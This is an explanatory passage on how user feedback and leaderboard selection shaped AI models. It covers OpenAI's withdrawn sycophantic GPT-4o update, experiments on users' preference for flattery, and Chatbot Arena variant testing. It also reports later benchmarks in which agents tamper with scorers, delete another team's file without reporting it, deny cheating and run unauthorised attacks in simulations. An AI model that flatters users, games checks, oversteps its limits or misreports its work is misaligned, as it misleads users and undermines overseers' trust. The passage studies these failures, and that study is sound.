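Language models played most of the clients and voters in the experiments above. AI companies also let real people help choose a model, usually through A/B tests. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered people too much.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

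GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. According to the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had wanted to make the model's personality feel more intuitive but focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the release decision in much more detail.

OpenAI often builds an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, it scores the model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresh data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

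Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal subtracts 3 points for flattery and each of three changes adds 1.5. With only one change, flattery still has a net penalty of 1.5 points, so the model learns to avoid it. All three together give it a net reward of 1.5 points, a problem that testing each change separately would not reveal.

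The combined model then went through the usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Impressions from extended use | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
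| Sycophancy evaluation | Not yet part of the release process | None |

OpenAI also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. It tested for deception and hallucination (stating invented facts) mainly to track progress.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions should outweigh good test results and satisfied users. It chose to release the model and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. The model praised people too freely, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

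Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates before release. In its first account, it said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. Individual users would then do part of the selecting, and they may pick the personality that flatters them.

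### How OpenAI compared the candidates

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

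OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which they returned had become an important measure. A higher return rate is weak evidence that a new version is better for its users. OpenAI argues that people come back because the product is useful, but a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people might use a chatbot more.

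The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI said its internal testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. If the employees are right, sycophancy was hidden only in the sense that no score included it. People inside the company had noticed it, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user figures than to their objection.

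OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. The rollback was only partial, because GG was one of the last couple of updates, which chief executive Sam Altman had said were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. As in population-based training, choosing a version meant taking all of its weights, so OpenAI couldn't restore an older personality without losing those gains unless it trained the model further.

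### What training did and what selection did

OpenAI's explanation mainly concerns the training term of the Price equation, not the selection term. Staff examined how they had made HH and concluded that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked.

Choosing among a handful of finished models can't produce a model more sycophantic than the most sycophantic candidate. If there were five candidates and sycophancy had a correlation of 0.3 with the user figures, the winner would on average be about 0.35 standard deviations more sycophantic than the typical candidate (1.16 × 0.3). That might matter if the candidates differed a lot, but they may have been much alike if they had all learned from the same feedback signal.

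Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper gives sycophancy scores for the rejected candidates, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the final choice contributed to the released model's sycophancy. Running the same sycophancy test on every candidate would show this. If HH scored well above the average of the others, choosing by user approval made the released model more sycophantic, but if all the candidates scored alike, nearly all of the sycophancy came from training.

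The selection stage did fail in another way, by letting HH through. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks in the A/B test. Testing on new users protects against a lucky result, but these users presumably liked praise for the same reasons as the users whose clicks had shaped the model, so the A/B test wasn't an independent check on that part of the training. The expert testers came closer to being an independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

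### Whether users prefer sycophantic models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three controlled experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The experiments varied sycophancy and kept most other things the same, which OpenAI's comparison of whole models could not do.

In one study, eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on average. Neither the April update nor OpenAI alone can explain these results, because the GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024 and the models came from several companies.

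In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic version. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, except trust, which ran from 0 to 7.

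| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

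In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the flattery influenced their judgement just as much.

For the live chat, the margin of error in an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), implies that individual ratings of the likelihood of returning had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so sycophancy raised the ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked to the sycophantic model would be keener to return about 59 per cent of the time. This preference is modest, but an A/B test with thousands of users would easily detect it, and a developer who always kept the version with the better figures would choose the sycophantic model.

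The experiments probably exaggerate the preference developers would see, because the two models differed much more than candidates for release usually do. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people would enjoy the second model, and it wasn't necessarily more honest, since it condemned users whatever they had done. The researchers didn't include a neutral model for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

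Participants also stated their intention to return after only one conversation, and some may never have done so. OpenAI's figures measure actual returns, but HH differed from its rivals in ways other than sycophancy. The experiments and the GPT-4o case have different weaknesses, and both suggest that users favour sycophancy in the short term.

### When users object

The users who tried HH in the A/B test liked it, but many others ridiculed it after the release. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI withdrew the model because of these complaints, so users can select against sycophancy as well as for it.

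The number of users who objected is less clear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and don't report that people left ChatGPT. The evidence therefore indicates that flattery damaged the company's reputation, but not that it drove customers away.

People in an A/B test see only their own conversations and may take praise as a fair opinion. After a public release, they can compare answers and find that the same model praises everyone. The live-chat experiment somewhat supports this explanation, because participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that warnings or education could help people recognise flattery, but they did not test whether this would change which model people prefer.

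Some users have also objected to a less sycophantic model. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional ideas, and outside experts judged it safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by year's end.

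GPT-5 differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so the complaints don't reflect only a demand for flattery. But the two episodes make it doubtful that market pressure alone will remove the trait. Users objected to flattery that was extreme enough to be funny, but they seem drawn to milder approval that could be mistaken for good judgement.

### Selection on a public leaderboard

Some companies also tested candidates outside their own products, trying many private versions of a model on the voting site Chatbot Arena before choosing one to release. Singh and colleagues audited the site using data from about 2 million votes. Besides the 27 Meta variants mentioned earlier, they found 16 more from Meta on the site's separate leaderboard for images and 10 from Google on the main one. They found no private variants from universities.

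A company that publishes only its best result benefits from luck (the winner's curse) and from any real differences among its variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined gain, but their paper reports it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These estimates can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum.

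Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated that testing 50 variants would inflate the winner's score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the inflation would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It added that its policy, published in March 2024, let any provider test as many variants as the site had room for. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

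The paper's experiment with two identical copies of a model can be used to estimate roughly how much luck contributes. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. If 27 equally good variants were each tested that briefly, the highest-rated one would be overrated by about 22 points on average. That figure would fall with more votes, as Arena says, so luck alone can't produce a lasting gain of 100 points.

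Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, while Arena was defending its own policy. In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed because he thought this skipped over the main problem, which is that a vendor can test dozens of models and leave the poor scores unpublished.

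Collecting new votes on the chosen variant corrects for a lucky score, but not for selection of a trait that voters like. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true to the extent that votes reflect quality. If flattery had a correlation of 0.3 with a variant's rating, the highest-rated of 27 variants would on average be 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the typical one, and new voters would keep rewarding that flattery. Singh and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so it is unknown whether this happened to any released model.

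"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a model can learn what the leaderboard rewards. When Arena data made up 70 per cent of the examples used to fine-tune a model, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, was 49.9 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent without such data. The training did little to improve performance on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. Still, the result suggests that a high rating on one kind of question may not reflect general ability, although the gain here came from training and not from choosing among variants.

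### Differences in cheating among current models

User votes and return rates are poor ways to detect an agent that cheats, since the user may see only a finished task. Independent testing can reveal cheating that users miss. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

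*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

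The table combines results from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
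| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps between models mean little. Five repeats of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, and 0.8 per cent of 125 is one run, so the top two models are practically tied, even if some scenarios have several variants. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

Buyers could choose between models based on these differences, but the results don't show that selection produced them. The developers used different training data, reward signals and safety training, and any of these could change how often a model cheats. Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so the developer explains only part of the variation. Some models may also recognise the tests. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which makes it hard to train on them, but a model can still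 notice that a situation looks artificial. As described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less on one task when the prompt identified it as part of a benchmark.

A buyer should also be careful about generalising from a low score. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a warning that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of trouble where more is at stake, but a model that rarely cheats on minor tasks may still misbehave elsewhere. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers an earlier model in the same series as the top scorer. In simulated hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

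The Institute had also tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks earlier in the year. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A customer who relied on the model's own account would therefore often have missed the cheating.

Gray Swan has ties to Anthropic, one of the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* lists Anthropic's system cards among the safety evaluations its research has informed. The ranking doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, whose models ranked below OpenAI's best, but several independent tests would serve buyers better than one.

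The tracker also covers sycophancy. In a report dated 12 November 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent on the sycophancy benchmark and 30.7 per cent on one for dark patterns, which are manipulative ways of steering users. The sycophancy score can't be compared with the 51 per cent that Cheng and colleagues found on the Reddit posts, because the tests differ, so it doesn't show whether models have become less sycophantic since 2025. Repeating the Reddit test on current models would allow a direct comparison.
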